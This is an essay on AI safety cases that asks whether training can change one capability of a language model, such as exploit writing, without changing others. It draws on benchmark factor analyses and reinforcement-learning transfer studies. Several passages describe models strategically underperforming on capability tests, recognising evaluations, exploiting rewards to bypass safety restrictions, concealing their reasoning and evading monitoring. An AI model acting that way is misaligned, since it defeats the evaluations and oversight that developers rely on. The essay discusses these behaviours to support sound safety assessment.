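# Can training change one AI capability without changing the others?

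## What are the three assurance arguments, and what could defeat them together?

An assurance argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that an AI system will not cause a specified harm. The companies that build the most capable language models make such arguments before they release a model, and sometimes before they let their own staff use it. They can argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that something would stop the harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. If one argument fails, a developer who has made all three can rely on the other two, unless the same event defeats all three. Whether one event could do so depends in part on whether training can change one of a model's abilities without changing the others.

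Suppose a company plans to release a model that writes and runs code. Somebody with little technical training might use it to attack a water utility's control software, by having it find a flaw and write the program that exploits it. The company could make an inability argument, that the model is too weak at this work to be of real help, even with every restriction removed and an expert trying hard to get its best performance. It could make a safeguard argument, that the model has the skill but refuses such requests, a second program flags suspicious conversations, and staff close the accounts behind them. Or it could make a propensity argument, that the model would not choose to carry out such an attack even if it had the means. Because a human attacker supplies the intention, this last argument matters most when the model acts on its own, for example as an agent inside a company's network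 that might break into a machine because that is the quickest way to finish a task.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own risk policy. This made an inability argument hard to sustain. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and worked on monitoring, security and alignment (training a model so that it behaves as its developer intends). Monitoring and security support a safeguard argument, and alignment supports a propensity argument.

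### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. Its four components are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as access only through the company's own servers. The developer has the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer gives them convincing reasons not to.

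Safety cases come from industries such as energy and petrochemicals, where safety once meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push companies to assess their systems as a whole. Some critics think safety cases give false comfort, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Safety cases are harder to make for language models because developers discover a model's abilities after training rather than engineering them line by line, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Companies have still adopted the method, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

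*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an inability argument would look like for cyberattacks. The developer's objective is to show that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It draws up risk models, each with a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer cannot safely test that directly, so it picks proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a specially prepared system to retrieve hidden text. It then measures how well the model does, alone or helping a person, and argues that the result falls short of the apprentice's level.

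Each step depends on a further claim: that the list of risk models is complete, that the tasks resemble real attacks, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring for them after release.

The template also takes a shortcut by having the developer examine only the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern for harder ones. This assumes that cyber skill is more or less a single ability. If it is several, a model could fail at an easy attack and still help with a hard one.

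### How the three arguments relate to earlier schemes

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for safety into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. The three-part division used here adapts that scheme, and inability means the same in both. A control argument is that the system cannot cause the harm given the measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system behaves as intended even though it could do harm. A deference argument is that credible AI advisers vouch for the system.

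The safeguard argument covers control, except for unlearning, and also includes resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what its training taught it to refuse). Clymer and colleagues put jailbreak resistance under trustworthiness because it concerns how the model behaves. In the threefold division, refusals are a safeguard because developers use them for the same purpose as filters and the same attackers try to get past both. The rest of trustworthiness is the propensity argument. Deference is not a separate argument here, because it works only once somebody has shown that the advisers are trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues list unlearning, which means changing a finished model so that it loses specified knowledge, as an example of control, but it fits under inability because it aims to make the model unable to do something.

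Others use similar groupings. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a three-level hierarchy of inability, control and alignment. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider one danger, a model that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They ask whether the model can do this, whether it will, and whether serious harm would follow.

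Buhl and colleagues thought that early safety cases would rest on inability arguments, since tests for dangerous capabilities already existed, and that later ones mostly could not, since models would eventually cross the thresholds. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from inability arguments to control and then to trustworthiness. Astra fits this prediction, as does OpenAI's November 2026 statement that it relies heavily on security and sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment.

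Because of this ordering, a developer turns to the safeguards and propensity arguments when its model has become too capable for the inability argument to hold, which is also when those two arguments are hardest to defend.

### Capability and disposition

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. They add that the two can combine in many ways. A propensity, such as a habit of answering questions without the necessary information, need not involve anything like a wish.

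Capabilities and dispositions also affect measured success differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model of test-taking in which the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic curve. In this model, more capability always raises the probability of success. For a disposition, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the result so that its peak is 1. Now θ is the strength of the disposition, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

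Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system chooses the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both do badly even though they can multiply. If the upper limit goes to infinity, a system can never have too much of the disposition, and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

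A model that refuses to write attack code will score badly on a test of attack skill whether or not it has the skill. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (published at artificialintelligenceact.eu) therefore asks companies to give evaluators the model version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model (one trained without refusals) if it exists. A good score on a test of behaviour can also mislead, because the model may have lacked the skill to do anything worse.

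### What each argument rests on

A driver is an ability or tendency that strengthens or weakens one of the arguments when it changes. The inability argument in the cyber case has two main drivers. One is field knowledge, such as how common programs fail, what an exploitable flaw looks like, and which tools attackers use. The other is the skill to carry out long tasks, because a real intrusion takes many steps, some of them fail, and the attacker has to notice and try something else. A model with extensive field knowledge but little skill at long tasks may explain attacks well and still be poor at carrying them out. It could still help a person who supplies the persistence.

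The safeguard argument depends on how reliably the model refuses and on how well attackers, or the model itself, can get around the protections. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that jailbreaks had made refusals easy to circumvent. Monitoring depends on the model as well as the monitor. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat while it reasons is easier to catch than one that leaves the intention out. A control argument, as Clymer and colleagues use the term, must hold in the worst case, where some users and models pursue their best available strategy for causing harm, so any gain in the ability to find such strategies weakens it.

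The propensity argument depends on the model's dispositions and, less obviously, on its ability to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This ability weakens the evidence about the model's dispositions without making them worse, because good behaviour under test no longer shows how the model behaves elsewhere. Balesni and colleagues describe how it could also weaken the inability argument. In their example, a model with very high cyber skill strategically underperforms on the capability tests, and its evaluators class it as medium risk.

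Showing that a model is too unaware to recognise tests is not enough to show that it could not do serious harm of its own accord. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* objects that this reverse argument also requires proof that every route to harm needs awareness and stealth. An agent could, for example, break into a machine openly to finish its task without either.

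### What each stage of training can change

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. It gains most of its knowledge at this stage, including knowledge of software flaws, so this is the stage that developers target with data filtering (removing text on a subject before training). They have only coarse control over the result, because the model learns whatever helps it predict text, whether or not they want it to.

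Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example answers, using far fewer examples than pretraining. Depending on the examples, it can turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions, improve its skill in one field, or teach it to decline certain requests. Evaluators also use it for elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. Clymer and colleagues called it the gold standard for inability arguments, because if training on worked demonstrations fails to bring out an ability, that is strong evidence that the model lacks it.

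In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and the training process rewards the better ones. Rewards based on human ratings mostly shape dispositions such as tone and willingness to refuse. Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to checkable problems and is meant to improve skill, but it may also change dispositions. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, relaying a report by Axios, describes a worry that more capable models are also better at exploiting the reward, and could learn to bypass safety restrictions when that raises the score. The same article reports, from unnamed sources, that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. If so, training meant to improve problem-solving could weaken both a safeguard and a propensity argument.

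### One cause or several

The three arguments could all fail for the same reason. Researchers who compare models across many benchmarks can extract a shared component from the scores, which they call general capability. Suppose a new training run raises it sharply. The model now has more knowledge and can work for longer, so the inability argument fails. It is also better at finding gaps in its monitoring, and attackers can use it to help write their jailbreaks. It recognises tests more often too, so its record of good behaviour loses its value as evidence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) states that layers of safety techniques help only to the extent that they fail under different conditions. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the failures are correlated.

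The worry is weaker for the safeguards and propensity arguments than for the inability argument, which enough cyber skill defeats almost by definition. Whether greater capability undermines the other two is an empirical question. Capability can also strengthen safeguards. A more capable model may recognize a disguised request that would fool a weaker one, and OpenAI expects models soon to do most security work, including defence against other models. Greater skill also doesn't by itself give a model worse dispositions.

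On the rival view, each argument depends on a different capability dimension, meaning a group of abilities that rise and fall together but can be stronger or weaker than other groups. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a method that rates every task on several separate scales of demand and gives each model a profile instead of a single score. If a model's knowledge of exploits comes mainly from text about exploits, its refusals from examples of refusing, and its ability to recognise tests from familiarity with tests, a developer could in principle provide one of these in training and withhold another.

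The EU Code of Practice has separate headings for capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (features of a model's set-up and surroundings, such as how easily an attacker can strip out its guardrails), but items listed separately can still increase together. Its fourteen capabilities include offensive cyber skill, which bears on the inability argument; the ability to evade human oversight, which bears on the safeguards argument; and the ability to recognise an evaluation, which bears on the propensity argument. Long-horizon planning, also on the list, plausibly contributes to all three.

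A correlation across existing models would not settle the matter either. Developers usually improve many things at once from one model to the next, so abilities with separate causes would still rise together. The two views differ on what happens when a developer deliberately changes one driver and leaves the rest of the training alone. The answer may well depend on the driver. A developer might manage to keep knowledge of exploits out of a model that still recognises every test, and would then have a sound inability argument for cyberattacks but very little evidence about propensity.

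## How can one tell that training moved one capability and not another?

Most evidence on whether language models have one broad ability or several comes from comparing finished models. Researchers collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and look at which scores rise and fall together. The method comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Language models show the same pattern, usually more strongly. But these comparisons give little information about what happens to a model's other abilities when training changes one of them, which a developer needs to know to keep the three assurance arguments from failing together.

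### What benchmark scores have in common

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each task. It estimates a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations between tasks' scores. A task's loading on a factor measures how closely scores on the task follow that factor. Principal component analysis is a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, or spread, between models.

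Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models, but a Bayesian analysis better suited to small samples produced much the same factors. The factors also correlated with each other (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning), so they may share a common component.

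Larger samples have mostly pointed to a single factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) narrowed 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard to 591 reasonably distinct models and compared their scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people, and the tests' average loading on this factor was 0.81. They had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, covering knowledge and reading. They caution that their tests were less varied than a good human test battery, which may have inflated the general factor.

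*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) found a similar pattern in Danish, with one component explaining 75% of the variance across eight tasks.

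It is much less clear what this general factor consists of. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis of 4,395 models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. This factor tracked the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which accounted for about 47% of its variation. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that included size explicitly and related ability to scores by an S-shaped curve, two large factors replaced the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the explained variance.

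Most of that effect seems to come from the curve, however, because a version with the curve but without size split the variance almost identically, at 41% and 37%. Removing the effect of size from the raw scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of what the tasks share, but probably not all of it.

Release date is another candidate, since later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer (2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*) examined 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. One component explained 90% of the variance in their scores, and 77% after Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's linear trend over time.

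Krakauer also subtracted the component, found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general trend. The average is weak evidence of specialisation because all five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the component. What remains of the five scores must therefore roughly cancel out, which alone makes the average correlation about −1/4. The positive correlation of 0.59 that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions is more informative.

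*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. In the chosen structure, each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. A structure with six unrelated factors predicted held-out answers almost as well, but it left out the correlations between benchmarks. Larger models scored higher mainly on the general factor. Instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) was associated with a much higher specific factor for a test of following instructions and a lower one for a test of reasoning about stories, although the second association was far less stable. The scores therefore reflect something besides general capability, and it appears to respond to training.

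Some organisations now combine benchmark results into a single number, as the research group Epoch AI does with 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of them, and gives a higher value to models that do well on harder ones. This allows comparisons between models released years apart, even when the older benchmarks have become too easy. The benchmarks largely rank models alike. In a set of 17, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and the correlation was nearly as high between different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as within one (0.79).

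Such an index cannot show whether two models with the same value have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that the main component doesn't explain. That component explained about half the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that are good at acting as agents from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

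### Why correlations cannot settle the question

The statistical models behind these results have a simple core. Put every benchmark on a scale where scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across models. The score on benchmark j is then

x_j = λ_j g + s_j,

where g is general capability, λ_j is the benchmark's loading on it, and s_j is a part specific to that benchmark. The specific parts are independent of g and of each other. If g also has standard deviation 1, the correlation between benchmarks j and k is λ_j λ_k.

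Suppose one benchmark measures writing software exploits, another measures knowledge of European history, and both have a loading of 0.87. Their scores correlate at 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76, and general capability accounts for about three quarters of the variance in each. A developer then trains one model in a way that changes only the specific part of its exploit score, raising that part by 1. The model's exploit score rises by one standard deviation, and its history score stays the same. This is consistent with the equation, and the correlation across hundreds of models barely changes.

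The specific part has a standard deviation of only about 0.49 in this example, so the developer has moved it by twice the usual spread. But that spread reflects only the differences developers have created so far. Most of them want models that are good at nearly everything, and few have tried to make one that is excellent at history and very bad at exploits.

The factor g also doesn't have to be an ability inside the model. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, with a "contingent" world, in which models have many separate abilities and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Suppose that, in the contingent world, skill at exploits came entirely from text about computer security, and knowledge of history entirely from text about history. A company with a bigger budget would train a larger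 model on more of both. Exploit and history scores could still correlate at 0.76, but g would measure the company's budget. Leaving out the security text would lower the exploit score without changing the history score. In the deep world, the same omission might lower the exploit score much less, since a generally capable model could work out part of what it had never read.

The two worlds can produce the same table of correlations, so adding more models to the sample doesn't help tell them apart. Adjusting for size or release date removes only those two influences and leaves others, such as data quality or the engineers' skill. Kearns acknowledges that the analysis is observational and cannot support causal claims, and suggests intervening on the circuits inside a network instead.

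Low correlations can mislead too. If the sample in the example contained only models of similar general capability, which cut the variance of g to a quarter, the correlation would fall from 0.76 to about 0.44, even though nothing about how the models work had changed. Krakauer found that the main component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four from the period when reasoning models arrived. Four models are too few to tell whether the abilities became more independent or the later models were simply more similar in general capability.

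Comparisons between tuned and untuned models have a similar weakness. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). These correlations suggest a trade-off between the two abilities, but tuned models were not always worse at language modelling. OpenAI's smallest instruction-tuned model scored −4.00 on language modelling, against −0.51 for its untuned namesake, while one of the largest scored 0.45 against 0.13. Even these paired comparisons don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the two models may differ in other ways.

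### One model, one change

A better test compares copies of a single model. One copy gets the intervention, for example training meant to remove knowledge of exploits. Another copy, the control, gets the same procedure for the same number of steps, on text of similar length and format about an unrelated subject such as gardening. The control is needed because almost any further training changes a model slightly. If history scores fall by two points in both copies, removing exploit knowledge did not cause the fall. Repeating both procedures with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

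The researchers then test both copies on the target ability, on neighbouring abilities that plausibly share knowledge or skills with it, and on distant ones that share little. For assurance, they should also measure what the other two arguments depend on, such as how reliably the model refuses harmful requests and how often it recognises a test. The effect on each ability is the treated copy's score minus the control's. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

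| Ability tested | Relation to the target | Control copy | Treated copy | Effect in percentage points | Effect in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing exploits | Target | 58% | 30% | −28 | −1.17 |
| Basic programming | Neighbouring | 98% | 96% | −2 | −0.71 |
| European history | Distant | 78% | 78% | 0 | 0 |
| Recognising tests | Driver of another argument | 70% | 69% | −1 | −0.05 |

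Selectivity is the size of the effect on the target divided by the size of the effect on something else:

selectivity = |effect on target| / |effect on other ability|.

Percentage points can make an intervention look more selective than it is when scores are near the top of a benchmark, as both copies' basic programming scores are here. The intervention in the table changes the exploit score by 14 times as many percentage points as the programming score, but the treated copy still makes twice as many programming errors as the control (4% instead of 2%).

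Measuring score changes in log-odds solves part of the problem. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If success follows the logistic curve σ(a(θ − b)) from the previous section, a given change in ability changes the log-odds by the same amount wherever the model starts. Measured in log-odds, selectivity is about 1.6 instead of 14.

That figure holds only if the two benchmarks are equally steep. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark in its index, and some curves are steeper than others. On a steeper curve, the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score. If the programming benchmark were twice as steep as the exploit benchmark, the same drop in log-odds on it would mean half as much lost ability, and selectivity would be about 3.3, a third and quite different value from the same four scores.

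No common unit is perfect. Dividing by the steepness of Epoch AI's curves expresses each effect as the change in general capability that would normally produce it. This is reasonable, but it assumes a single scale of capability. Researchers could also divide by the spread of scores among comparable models. Whichever unit they choose, they should publish the whole table with its margins of error, because the ratio is unstable when the denominator is small. In the example, the ratio for history is infinite, but a chance difference of half a point would make it finite.

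A selective intervention can also be too weak to matter. If a model that scores 30% on the exploit benchmark can still help a novice attack a water utility, the inability argument fails, even if training preserved the model's knowledge of history.

A positive result from this kind of test is stronger evidence than a negative one. One clean separation, repeated with proper controls, shows that training can change one ability without changing the other in that model. A failure to separate them may only show that the method was crude. For example, training with too high a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) could damage all the model's abilities at once, when a more careful method would have spared some. A separation in a small model also doesn't guarantee one in a large model, which may have more ways of reaching the same answer.

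### How a separation can be false

A benchmark can show that a capability was lost only if the model scored well above chance before training. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%. If the starting model scores 26% on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), training could wipe out what little skill it has and the score would hardly move. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that they had removed exploit writing and spared reverse engineering. Very high scores can also hide changes, and Krakauer treats scores above 90% as too compressed to tell models apart. Researchers can avoid both problems by using tasks with a wide range of difficulty, so that the control copy gets a good share right and a good share wrong.

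Training can also make a model better at a particular answer format. A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice chemistry questions may get better at choosing between options. Its chemistry score would then rise relative to its score on an open-answer physics test, even if it had learned no chemistry. Format can affect scores substantially. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same text puzzles with eight options and with open answers. GPT-5 scored 54.0% with options and 60.5% without them, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0% to 38.5%. A matched control that tests a different subject in the same format detects much of this effect, and testing each ability in at least two formats detects more.

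In that comparison, the experimenters switched off step-by-step reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 because the reasoning used up the model's output limit on these puzzles, but they left it on for GPT-5. Some of the difference may therefore come from the settings. In a separate comparison of four models, switching reasoning off improved their multiple-choice scores on the text puzzles.

Poor elicitation can easily make training seem to have changed one capability and not another. Training may leave a capability intact but make the model refuse, answer too briefly, or respond badly to a prompt that used to work. If researchers then give the trained and untrained copies identical prompts, the trained copy looks less capable than it is. They should instead put equal effort into each copy, searching separately for the best prompts, tools and settings, and fine-tuning it on worked examples of the task.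 If the gap closes, training changed how readily the model uses the capability, not whether it has it.

A table of effects covers only the abilities that were tested. Burnell and colleagues point out that the results of any factor analysis depend on which tasks go into it, and the same is true of such a table. An intervention might leave programming, history and chemistry unchanged while making the model much better at recognising tests, and a table without a row for test recognition would show high selectivity. No one can test everything, but a developer can at least start with the abilities whose change would most weaken the other assurance arguments, and then add some that nobody expects to change.

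The hardest case is knowledge that a model retains but no longer shows in its answers. The model may fail every question about exploits, whatever prompt the testers try, because training has stopped it from retrieving the information but left most of it in place. Researchers can check for this by testing relearning, the return of removed knowledge through further training. They fine-tune the treated model on a small amount of exploit material and measure how fast its score recovers, then do the same with a comparable model that was never trained on the subject. If the treated model recovers after fifty examples and the other needs thousands, much of the knowledge was probably still there.

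How much this matters depends on who can train the model. An attacker who can only send prompts may never reach the hidden knowledge, but one with a copy of the model's parameters can do the fine-tuning themselves. An argument that the model is unable to help such an attacker therefore has to count any capability that a little more training would restore.

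## Does reinforcement learning on reasoning improve only reasoning?

Developers often focus reinforcement learning for reasoning on mathematics, because a program can check the answers. They usually hope the model will get better at other things too, but broader improvement is a problem for assurance, because it may extend to the skills whose weakness the inability argument relies on. A developer who wants a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at writing exploits needs training that improves mathematics and leaves other abilities roughly unchanged.

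### How a reward changes a model

A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, typically eight or sixteen. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives it a reward R of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than the rest of its group:

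A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / sd(R).

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. When all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

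Reinforcement learning rewards the whole answer without showing the model how to reach it, so training reinforces whatever right answers tend to have in common. That may be a useful algebraic trick, a habit of checking results, a longer chain of reasoning, or just putting the final answer where the grading program looks for it. The last three could also help on problems outside mathematics.

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, usually makes every token of somebody else's text likelier, whether or not the model would ever have written anything similar.

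### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters. The training data consisted entirely of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and rewarded correct final answers. They fine-tuned two other copies on solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. One of these copies was trained on long reasoning traces and the other on more direct answers.

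The table gives scores in percent. The last column is the effect of reinforcement learning in log-odds, calculated from the scores.

| Benchmark | Subject | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | Effect of reinforcement learning (log-odds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | +2.13 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | +1.55 |
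| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | +0.48 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | +0.61 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | +2.76 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | +0.11 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | +0.04 |

In mathematics the two methods did about equally well. Elsewhere, reinforcement learning spared instruction following and raised programming and science. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces raised science by nearly as much, but it lowered the programming score and cut IFEval by 27 points. This damage was not the price of a large gain in mathematics, because the copy trained on direct answers reached only 16.0 on AIME24 and still fell to 41.4 on IFEval. (IFEval tests compliance with explicit instructions, such as a required format, so it gives no information about refusals.)

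Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved mathematics most, but a good part of the gain carried over to science and programming. With AIME24 as the target, its selectivity was about 3.5 against GPQA and 4.4 against LiveCodeBench. With MATH500 as the target, the figures were 2.5 and 3.2.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a Transferability Index. For each group of benchmarks g, they average the relative gains over the base model,

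ΔR_g = average over b in g of (R_b,trained − R_b,base) / R_b,base,

and divide by the relative gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math.

An index above zero means positive transfer. The reinforcement-learning copy had an index of +79.6 for other reasoning tasks and +29.3 for non-reasoning tasks, while the copy fine-tuned on reasoning traces had an index of −41.2 for non-reasoning tasks. Among more than 20 published models, those trained by reinforcement learning also had consistently higher indices, but the models differed in many other ways.

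The index is fragile, because a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. ACPBench supplies about 87% of the reinforcement-learning copy's relative gain on other reasoning tasks. Leaving it out lowers the index to about 15. CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation on which the base model scored 10.0, has the same effect on the non-reasoning index, which falls from 29 to about 5 without it. The copy trained on direct answers has the highest index of all for other reasoning, +741.5, mostly because it learned so little mathematics, and its programming and medical scores actually fell. The single scores are a better guide. (The paper's average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning copy on other reasoning is also wrong, since its four scores average 51.0.)

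### How much of the gain is answer format?

The jump on ACPBench from 10.7 to 65.4 is too large to attribute to better reasoning alone. All three trained copies scored between 65.4 and 69.3, and the copy that had barely improved on AIME24 scored highest, a ranking that better reasoning is unlikely to have produced. ACPBench questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so even guessing should earn at least 25%. The base model had no instruction tuning, so presumably many of its answers were in a form that the scoring program could not read.

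On that assumption, learning the format accounts for at least 14 of the 55 points and could account for nearly all of them. Showing the base model a few worked examples of the format before each question would be an easy way to find out. The experiment had no matched control copy to separate the two effects.

The format of a model's answers can also make the damage look worse than it is. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up information by asking it to choose between two answers. The copy fine-tuned on reasoning traces scored 2.3, down from 35.7. A model that had only lost knowledge would still guess right about half the time. Huan and colleagues also asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, and the fine-tuned model filled its response with "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Some of the apparent loss of ability is probably a habit of reasoning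 aloud when the task doesn't call for it.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) gives a cleaner estimate of transfer because its base model already formatted answers correctly on the test used, a set of school word problems called GSM8K. After training on counterexamples to mathematical statements, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.83 to 0.88 with reinforcement learning but was 0.82 with supervised fine-tuning alone. Some transfer therefore occurs even when formatting is not an issue, though here the gain was five points and the test was still in mathematics.

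### Which abilities gain, and which do not

The subject a model is trained on matters less for some abilities than for others. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single field. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles came from 36 other types of task. The table shows gains in percentage points.

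| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves puzzles improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, though the puzzles are unlikely to have taught it much algebra. Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and that any of the four kinds of training helped it use what it had learned. Logic and puzzles, which they think were rarer in pretraining, each improved a lot only when the model was trained on that kind of problem.

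The science column is harder to interpret. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, and training on mathematics raised this to 19.6%. Because both scores are below chance, the nine-point gain may not reflect any improvement in science.

If their explanation is right, what a model gains from reasoning training depends on what it learned in pretraining. A model pretrained on a lot of text about software security might get better at exploits after training on mathematics, while one pretrained on little such text might not. The researchers did not test this, and their explanation is a conjecture about pretraining data they did not inspect.

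*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly uneven pattern with computer-generated problems and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores by 29.1 points and geometry scores by 22.3. Training on algebra lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text, by 2.3 points, and training on logic lowered the score on games by 0.8. Part of the reward was for correct formatting, and that part rose sharply at the start of training as the model learned the format. The published test scores count only accuracy, but a model can still score higher without reasoning better, by putting its answers in a readable format.

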